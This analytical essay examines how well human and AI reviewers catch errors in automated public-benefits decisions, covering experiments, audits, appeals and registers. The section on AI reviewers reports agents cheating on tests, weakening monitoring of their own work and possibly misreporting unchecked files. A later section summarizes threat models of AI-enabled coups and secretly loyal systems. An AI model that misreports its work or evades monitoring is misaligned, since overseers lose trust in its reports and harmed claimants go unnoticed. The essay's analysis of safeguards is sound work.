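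The direction of an error matters because the systems in Michigan and Australia mostly erred against claimants. The experiment involved more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. An agency that chooses its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

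It is unclear why these teachers deferred to AI when the Dutch participants did not. The tasks differed, and people's experience of AI had changed a great deal between the two studies.

### Food-aid caseworkers and chatbots

The experiment closest to benefits work involved 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food aid but do not decide their claims. In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues asked each caseworker 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group worked alone and got 49 percent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer to every question. The researchers had selected these suggestions in advance rather than running a live chatbot, and they varied their overall accuracy from 53 to 100 percent.

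Suggestions raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Even the least accurate set of suggestions, which was right 53 to 73 percent of the time, raised it by 8 points. But on the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, those caseworkers were right only about 20 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the control group and 73 percent for caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion.

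Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which at least three quarters of the control group had answered correctly. Accuracy on these fell by about two thirds. The size of the effect is uncertain because only four questions were this easy, but wrong suggestions on these questions were the errors caseworkers were best equipped to catch. Years of experience made little difference to caseworkers' scores.

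The caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. They reported following the chatbot about 70 percent of the time. Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots.

An agency faces a difficult choice, because a chatbot can raise average accuracy while making the remaining mistakes more alike. If a correct suggestion adds 35 points to accuracy and a wrong one removes 18, a chatbot that is right more than about 34 percent of the time will raise the average on such questions. Caseworkers who are unsure of a rule make different guesses when they work alone, so one may correct another. If they all see the same wrong suggestion, a colleague's second opinion is much less useful.

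Government eligibility officers might resist more of the wrong suggestions because they know food-aid rules better than these caseworkers, who have to cover many programmes. But the questions imitated mistakes that government officers make.

Experiments inside working agencies are rarer and may measure something other than errors. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm cut the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. Suggested completion dates, tested separately, raised it by about 4 points. The managers had used their discretion to match cases to analysts, and the agency lost the benefit of that matching when it automated the task. However, on-time completion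 does not show whether analysts handled the cases correctly.

### Green's objection to human-oversight rules

If reviewers often miss errors, requiring human review may protect people less than it appears to. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He also argued that the policies legitimize bad systems, because the promise of a human reviewer makes a controversial algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm fails, in his view, attention turns to the reviewer, and vendors and agencies can "shirk accountability for algorithmic harms".

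Britain's child benefit checks fit this description quite well. HMRC pointed to the staff who carried out each suspension, but those staff had little basis for questioning the travel data.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This would put the burden of proof on the agency but would depend on honest disclosure. Australian officials left income averaging out of the proposal that went to cabinet, so members of the public reviewing the same document would have missed it too.

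The evidence against reviewers is also more mixed than Green's argument requires. Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County declined to follow many wrong scores. Even weak review can be worth having, since reviewers who catch one false accusation in five would spare 8,000 people out of 40,000. Green could reply that the agency might never have adopted the system without the promise of review, in which case it would have accused none of them. Whether requiring review helps therefore depends on what an agency would do without the requirement. Michigan ran MiDAS without promising any review, so a rule requiring review would have restrained the agency.

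Other organizations accept much of Green's criticism but would rather improve human review than move away from it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025) explains what effective oversight means in public benefits and gives agencies practical guidance. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, similarly argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that adding a person does not ensure better decisions unless the agency designs the role carefully. The EU's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so European agencies will have to decide what their reviewers should do.

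### What helps a reviewer

Reviewers do better when they have information that the system lacks. An interviewee for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, described a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment. The summary described something completely different. She caught the mistake when she read it, but it might otherwise have led to the wrong care plan. This anecdote is second-hand, but it shows the advantage of being able to compare an output with its source.

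In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists performed no better on average when they saw an AI prediction, but improved when they received contextual information about the patient. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading. An official reviewing a benefits file could easily make the second mistake. Suppose the official starts with no view either way and, after reading the file, thinks there is a 70 percent chance of fraud, while a model puts the chance at 80 percent. If the two judgments were independent, together they would imply a chance of about 90 percent. If both rest on the same employer's report, the model has added little, and a mistake in the report would distort both judgments.

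Asking reviewers to reach their own decision before they see a system's output can reduce overreliance on it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. Deciding first also takes time, which reduces the savings that automation was meant to bring, and it cannot help a reviewer who has no idea what the right answer is.

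Reviewers need enough time to use what they know. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 without one. When they had a suggestion to read, they may have spent less time on the question itself. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi 2025, in *Green*).

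Warnings have a modest effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of participants who were warned reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6 percent of the others. However, it is easier to report noticing errors than to catch a particular error. The Joint Research Centre's participants were also warned, but they did not follow the biased model any less than the fair one.

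There is less evidence on feedback and authority. The Joint Research Centre's participants complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. Neither the complaint nor the recommendation shows how much feedback would help. Green doubts that training and the power to override are enough alone. But without that power, a reviewer who recognizes an error cannot correct it, like the HMRC employee who could not close Maria's case.

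### Does using AI weaken the skill to check it?

All these experiments measure people's ability at one moment. A reviewer who does well in the first month may do worse after a year of relying on the system. The best-known evidence for this comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others.

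In the three months before the AI tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5 points).

Deskilling is one explanation, but this was an observational study, and other things changed. Even with the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was below the original rate, possibly because the later patients had fewer adenomas. The study also covers far more examinations from the later period (1,382) than from the earlier one, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. They kept practising without AI in almost half of the later examinations, so if the tool did affect them, it may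 have changed how attentively they searched rather than what they knew.

AI may also keep beginners from learning a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin describe a randomized trial at the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

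The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code does not work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to solve them. Among those with AI, programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score well, while those who had it write the code for them did poorly. This suggests that a trainee can use AI and still learn. However, the programmers chose how to use it, so the more able or motivated ones may have asked better questions.

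Both studies are an uncertain guide to casework. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a different skill from judging whether a claimant's story makes sense, and an official can reread a file or phone the employer. The Anthropic trial tested people immediately after a short session, whereas benefits officers learn over years from supervisors and appeals. Mistakes could also be harder to notice in casework, because an official who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear about it, while an endoscopist who removes a growth gets a laboratory result. Agencies could check whether staff can still judge claims themselves by regularly giving them old files to decide without the software, which would also give them practice.

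### Catching one case and noticing a pattern

Most of these experiments score reviewers on each output separately. But an agency also needs somebody to notice when several wrong outputs have the same cause. Suppose a software fault affects 20 of the files that one official reviews in a month, and she has a 20 percent chance of catching each error. She will correct about four and approve 16, so she would score poorly in an experiment. But she has a 79 percent chance of catching at least three, which may be enough to make her suspect the software.

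If the agency spreads the same 20 files among 20 officials, they will also correct about four, but each of those four officials will have seen only one error and will have little reason to suspect a pattern. How an agency divides its cases may therefore matter as much as how carefully its staff read them. The calculation assumes that the official misses errors at random. If she shares the software's mistaken reading of a rule, as Michigan's investigators may have done with averaged wages, she will probably miss all 20.

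The little evidence available suggests that people are bad at judging a system's overall reliability. After 45 questions, the Los Angeles caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). In the experiment on warnings, people who accepted biased advice more readily also tended to find the AI more helpful. But neither experiment gave people weeks to compare cases, colleagues to consult or a way to report a suspected fault.

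In a better test, researchers would give officials a realistic caseload for several weeks, plant one fault in the software and count the cases officials process before somebody reports it. They could compare staff who used to do the work by hand with staff who have only ever checked the software's answers. An agency with an archive of decided cases could run such a test before it chooses which jobs to cut.

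## Whether audits, appeals and AI reviewers can replace officials

An agency that has lost its experienced officials could try to find faults without relying on an official to come across an odd file by chance. It could check a random sample of decisions, learn from appeals and complaints, publish a list of the software it uses, or have one AI system review another's work. If these methods work well, losing staff matters much less than the earlier cases suggest, and an agency could even become better at catching mistakes.

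### How often casework goes wrong already

Casework often went wrong before AI, and SNAP, the US food-aid programme, measures its errors unusually well. Each state re-examines about 1,000 randomly chosen cases a year, according to APHSA (2026), an association of human-services agencies. Federal reviewers then repeat about half of the 50,000 state reviews nationwide, Fox 5 NY's *USDA* reports. They interview some recipients and ask for more documents, as Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) explains, so they can find mistakes that don't show in the original file.

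| Measure | Rate | Fiscal year | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment error rate | 10.62% | 2025 | Overpayments and underpayments, as a share of benefits |
| Active cases in error | 16.07% | 2023 | Households receiving too much or too little |
| Case and procedural error rate | 43.81% | 2024 | A refusal, suspension or termination with a wrong decision, a faulty notice or a faulty procedure |

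The Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the payment errors at $10.1 billion. The other two rates come from an annual report by the USDA Food and Nutrition Service and from FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group. Under the Service's definition, the last rate also counts cases in which a state correctly refused someone but sent an unclear letter, so FRAC is wrong to treat it as the share of eligible people whom states wrongly refused or cut off.

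These rates set a modest standard for software to beat, but they do not measure human error alone. Caseworkers already use software, and recipients make mistakes too. In fiscal 2023, agencies caused 57 percent of payment errors by value and recipients 42 percent. Agencies caused 82 percent of underpayments. The payment error rate also includes fraud and leaves out small errors, up to $57 a month in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*.

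A system could make fewer errors than caseworkers and still harm some people more. Suppose a state has 100,000 recipient households, and new software cuts the share of wrong cases from 16 to 10 percent, sparing 6,000 households. If the remaining 10,000 are all families with irregular earnings, the software may underpay the same families every month, whereas caseworkers' mistakes would have affected different people over time.

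### What a random sample can find

If a share p of an agency's decisions is wrong, the probability that a random sample of n decisions contains at least one wrong decision is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 percent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong decision. The total caseload hardly matters, so an agency that makes a million decisions needs a sample about the same size as one that makes ten thousand. Rarer errors need larger samples: 299 decisions if 1 percent are wrong, and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are.

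An auditor who opens a wrong decision must still recognize that it is wrong. In the table below, the share of wrong decisions stays at 5 percent while the auditor's ability to recognize them varies.

| Share of wrong decisions the auditor recognizes | Chance of finding at least one in 59 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 59 |
| Half | 78% | 119 |
| One in ten | 26% | 598 |
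| None | 0% | No sample is large enough |

The last row describes a real danger. Michigan's investigators seem to have accepted averaged wages as proof of fraud, and for years the highest Dutch court for benefit disputes upheld the rule that drove parents into financial ruin. An auditor taught the same rules would have approved those decisions, however many were sampled. Somebody has to know the right answer independently of the software and be able to gather facts missing from the file, as food-aid reviewers do when they interview a household.

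The auditor also has to distinguish a systemic error from ordinary mistakes. If 16 percent of cases already contain a mistake, a sample of 59 will include about nine. A new software fault that affects another 5 percent would add about three, an increase that could easily be due to chance. But someone who sorted the mistakes by cause would notice three with the same unusual cause, so an audit that reports only the total leaves out the information most useful for finding the fault.

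New Jersey's food-aid results suggest how such sorting can help. In fiscal 2023 the state's payment error rate was 35.7 percent. Reviewers blamed the agency for 84 percent of the errors by value, and put 76 percent in a residual category that covers matters such as arithmetic and monthly reporting, compared with 14 percent nationally. Unrelated mistakes would probably not have been so concentrated in one category. Debt Dispatch's blog post *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program’s Broken Incentive Structure* reports that the rate had fallen to 6.86 percent by fiscal 2025, and gives closer work with county offices and extra quality control as possible reasons. The audits may well have helped the state find the fault, but they do not prove how the state fixed it.

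An agency that audits itself has an incentive to find few errors. Idaho reported a case and procedural error rate of 6.8 percent in fiscal 2023, and federal reviewers raised it to 16.5 percent. Debt Dispatch cites a 2014 finding of quality-control problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, many of which were gaming the reviews. The incentive will grow in October 2027, when states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more must start paying part of the cost of benefits. The Kansas researchers calculated that their state's 2024 rate of 9.98 percent would have cost it about $40.8 million, and a rate of 10 percent about $61 million. A sample of 1,000 cases is too small to measure that 0.02-point difference, since even a simple percentage near 10 has a margin of error of almost 2 points either way.

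A state can also lower its payment error rate by paying fewer people. As FRAC points out, a state that refused every applicant would have no payment errors. Improper refusals should show up in the second measure, but if an applicant misses the required interview because nobody at the agency answers the phone, the state records the refusal as proper. An agency could therefore cut so many staff that applicants could not get through, and the harm would not show up in either rate.

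### Appeals, complaints and AI-written claims

Claimants know facts about their own lives that an auditor would struggle to find, so appeals can reveal errors that an audit sample misses. But people rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour, as with Denmark's dividend refunds, or against a decision they never heard about, as in Michigan.

Someone also has to compare the complaints to find shared causes. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* found that complaints about Avola, the tool that supports benefits decisions, go to the caseworker responsible for the case and that, according to the official documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. The municipality might therefore resolve every complaint without learning that several had the same cause.

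People outside government can do some of this work. The National Justice Project, an Australian legal organization, runs Hear Me Out, an AI platform that helps people make complaints. It stores the complaints in a structured form without names so that staff can look for patterns across institutions. *The Moving Frontier* (2026) reports that the platform assisted with more than 400 complaints during a six-month pilot in New South Wales. Four hundred complaints spread over many institutions will rarely expose a fault in any one system, but a larger collection could reveal problems that each agency sees only in part.

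AI is also changing how many submissions agencies receive. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for surges in claims, complaints and other submissions that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. They considered 2,288 government services in 12 countries and found 84 cases across 11 of those countries. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 cases. In 87 percent of the 84 cases, people used language models to write sophisticated legal text cheaply and did the rest by hand.

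In one large surge, German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55 percent more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and some of the courts largely attributed the rise to AI. A court that could handle only as many cases as before would add more than a third of the new cases to its backlog. Some letters were over 4,000 pages long. Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed, and the study included only examples where someone had publicly blamed AI, which probably excluded others.

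The surges could make systemic errors easier or harder to find. A parent who can't afford a lawyer can now challenge a wrong decision, and more challenges mean more chances to notice a pattern. But an official reading a 4,000-page letter has less time for the short one that describes the fault exactly. In Japan and Germany, officials dismissed consultation responses in batches. That may be reasonable for near-identical opinions about energy policy but would be dangerous for benefit complaints, where near-identical letters could be the first sign of a systemic error.

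Governments can respond fastest by making submissions harder. Fees, limits and required office visits all reduce the volume, and authorities had added some kind of barrier in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, which journalists and campaigners use to investigate faulty systems. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers mostly deter people who are poor or less comfortable with technology. These are often the people whose benefits a faulty system would cut.

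Structured forms may be a better answer, because they make complaints shorter and easier to compare. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that free-form US federal court complaints flagged as AI-written had a legal citation density about 51 percent higher than free-form complaints from before AI. Complaints on standard forms showed no such increase. But a form can hide a fault that its designers did not foresee, as Michigan's fixed list of answers did. A good complaint form therefore needs at least one open question and somebody who reads the replies.

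### Registers and cancelled systems

A public register of government software can help officials warn other departments about a mistake, but someone has to find the mistake first. Suppose officials in one department learn that a language model misreads payslips with two pay dates. If six other departments use the same model, the officials could find them in a complete register and warn them. Without the register, each department would have to discover the fault for itself.

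A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) confirms that British departments have had to record their algorithmic tools to a common standard since February 2024. In November 2026 the government acknowledged that it does not centrally track which AI models departments use. The records still help a citizen who wants to ask about a particular tool, but they are much less useful to an official who learns that a model is faulty and wants to know where else it is running.

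Australia's federal agencies mostly comply with a similar duty. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* tracks 126 agencies, of which 112 have published the required statement and 11 are exempt. It also traces wording that agencies copy from one another. Readers can learn little about any particular system from copied wording. The gaps are more basic at state level. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that only half of the ten agencies audited in New South Wales had reviewed their risk management for AI, and that four of the 15 projects examined had no cyber risk assessment.

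Cancelled systems offer some evidence of what makes governments act. *Automating Public Services* (Redden et al., 2022) studied 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The most common reason was that the government itself doubted whether the system worked. Criticism from campaigners, press investigations and legal action were also common reasons, and several often applied to the same system.

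This finding partly supports both sides. Agencies can evidently recognize a failing system, though the reasons for a cancellation do not show whether a caseworker, a manager or an analyst noticed first. Outside pressure often mattered too, so staff are not the only people who can force a correction. The study covers only systems that somebody had a reason to stop, so it cannot show how many faults went unnoticed.

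Outside pressure can take years to work, while an official with the power to correct a file can help the person affected the same day. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a seven-year dispute over the algorithm that allocated home care to disabled people in Arkansas and an eight-year dispute over Dutch childcare benefits. A dispute over a cash-assistance algorithm in Jordan was still going on after more than seven years.

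### Do digital governments fail less, or less visibly?

If substitutes for officials work, we might expect governments that digitize more to have fewer failures. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, found a similar pattern but interprets it more pessimistically. The study covers ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, it records whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported AI failures, contained any incident. It compares this with the country's score the year before on the United Nations' index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1.

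The model compares each country with itself over time. A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident that year. The estimate uses 80 observations and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second model's estimate is significant, but that model can use only the 48 observations from the six countries that had some years with incidents and some without.

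Niu suggests that digital administrations handle their mistakes internally, so fewer become public. Niu's evidence is that digitization did not predict the number of incidents per head once an incident had occurred. But the model behind this result appears to use all 80 observations, including years without incidents, so it may not separate how visible failures are from how often they happen.

Niu acknowledges that the same result would appear if the more digital governments were safer, since a government that fixes its mistakes and one that hides them would both have few reported incidents. The measure also counts incidents involving private companies, and it is hard to see how better online government services would suppress news about a company's chatbot. Niu cites Robodebt and the Dutch scandal as harms that grew quietly in highly digital states. These cases show that this can happen,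 but Niu chose them because they went wrong, so they can't show how often it does.

The study is therefore equally weak evidence that digitization hides failures or that it prevents them. Random audits could help settle the question because they sample cases whether or not anyone has complained. A fall in public incidents would probably mean the government was safer if the error rate in the sample also fell. Otherwise, it would only show that fewer failures were becoming public.

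### AI systems that check other systems

An AI reviewer can read every file, which no team of officials would have time to do. This matters most for rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 10,000, an agency that makes a million decisions a year will get about 100 of them wrong. A sample of 59 decisions will almost certainly contain none of these errors, but the AI reviewer could in principle find all of them and group them by cause. It could also recalculate old decisions whenever a court changed the law.

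An AI reviewer is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose 5,000 of an agency's 100,000 decisions are wrong, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors it would not make itself but only 10 percent of those it would. It will catch 4,500 errors if it would make none of them itself, but only 2,500 if it would make half. The agency might not notice the difference, because it would probably test the reviewer on mistakes it already knew about. The two systems could make the same mistakes because they use the same underlying model, learned from the same past decisions or received the same incomplete file.

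Incomplete files may be the hardest problem. MiDAS could not read claimants' faxes, so a second program with only MiDAS's data would also have found no replies. Niu proposes that, for each case, a system list the records it used, those it found but left out, and those it cut short, with a reason for each. Such a list would have shown at once that the tool reviewing contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs read only the opening pages.

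AI reviewers also need to learn from errors that people have identified. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) uses statistical prediction to identify why food-aid payments go wrong, and its data come from the human reviews described above. The public version of those data leaves out households that were completely ineligible, so a model trained on it would learn a lot about wrong amounts but nothing about people who should have received no payment. If an agency stopped its human reviews to save money, the AI reviewer would also gradually become out of date as the rules changed.

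Standard tests are little help in choosing an AI reviewer. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents. They looked for tests that used realistic government tasks, covered a whole process, and measured cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No test met all of their criteria. An agency would have to build its own test, for example from old cases that experienced officials had decided and courts had later reviewed.

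Unlike the older systems, AI agents can give false reports of their own work. In tests that the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026, agents cheated on their tasks in 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs, depending on the model. In October 2026, OpenAI described how some of its own agents had weakened the monitoring of their work. Neither case involved benefit files, so the rates are little evidence of how often an AI reviewer in a benefits office would misreport. But an agent that skipped half of its files and reported them all as checked would leave the agency worse off than having no reviewer, because managers would believe the skipped files had been checked.

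Robodebt and MiDAS applied a faulty rule consistently, so anyone who repeated a calculation would have got the same wrong answer and could have traced it to the rule. The fault stayed hidden because people concealed it. An AI agent's mistakes can be harder to trace, because repeating its work may not reproduce them and its own explanation is unreliable. An agency therefore needs a log that separate software records and that the agent cannot change.

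An AI reviewer also needs people to check some of the files it has approved. If experienced officials examined 59 approved files a month and found no errors, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the approved files were wrong. At half a day per file, this would take fewer than two full-time employees. A small expert team could do much of the error detection that once depended on hundreds of caseworkers, provided its members stayed skilled. Several hundred varied cases a year might give them enough practice, and new officials could train on the same files.

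### Officials as a check on power

Besides detecting mistakes, officials are worth keeping because they can refuse an unlawful order, delay it or tell the public. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders made this argument in *AI and Civil Service Purges* (2025), written as the US government was cutting its workforce. A leader who controls the software could change every decision at once, whereas changing how thousands of officials behave means persuading or replacing them, which takes time and attracts attention.

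Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their view, states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does this work, a government can more easily ignore its people, even if nobody planned that result. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025) consider deliberate seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Past coups needed many people to cooperate, any of whom could refuse, and obedient AI systems could remove that need. Davidson and colleagues also warn of AI systems secretly loyal to the people who built them.

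Audits cannot replace officials who refuse unlawful orders, because a government that intends to break the law can also stop the audits. But officials are not a reliable check either. Australian officials hid legal advice from the Ombudsman, and Dutch officials pursued innocent parents for years. Officials who can obstruct unlawful orders can also obstruct lawful ones from an elected government. Refusal also depends on protection from dismissal. Caputo notes that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended a ninety-year-old arrangement that let Congress shield expert agencies from removals by the president.

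Davidson and colleagues would build part of the check into the technology by requiring government AI systems to follow the law rather than any one person's orders, and by having outsiders test them for hidden loyalties. These measures might make an AI system more reliable than a frightened official, but they would not settle who decides what the law requires when the government and its critics disagree, as they did for years over income averaging.

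### The danger of moving too slowly

Keeping every official and adding more checks also has drawbacks. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America, argued in *AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity* (2024) that sensible guidance hardens into rigid requirements as it passes down through a bureaucracy. If AI safeguards harden this way, they could keep agencies from improving services that already fail people, such as veterans who wait months for a decision.

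*The AI Adoption Gap* (Lizka Vaintrob, 2025) describes another risk. If government adopts AI much more slowly than the rest of society, agencies may be unable to oversee companies or respond to a crisis, and may then have to adopt AI in a hurry. The surge in AI-written claims is an early example of this gap. A court that reads everything by hand cannot keep up with people who use AI to write, and in 21 of the 84 cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, authorities responded by introducing AI tools. Phoenix and Britain's child benefit checks also went wrong because they were rushed, so Vaintrob's concern is a reason to start careful testing early rather than to cut staff early.

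Caputo thinks governments have to choose between being capable and being accountable partly because they are so hard to understand. US regulators took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. Few outsiders could follow such a process, however many documents the agency published. Caputo wants a more "scrutable" state, where outsiders can identify the reasons for a decision and the officials responsible for it.

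Caputo proposes three legal changes. An agency would keep a file on each AI system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. The agency would have to follow a formal procedure when an update in effect changed the rule a system applies. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI against set standards, rather than because it claimed expertise. The second change would address a weakness in ordinary registers, which may be accurate when published but wrong a month later.

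The third change could give agencies a strong reason to audit, but whether it protected anyone would depend on the quality of the standards. Robodebt would have passed a standard that tested only arithmetic, and courts would then have had a reason to defer to the scheme. The standards would have to test whether decisions are lawful and whether the facts behind them are true, and writing them would require people who had decided such cases themselves.
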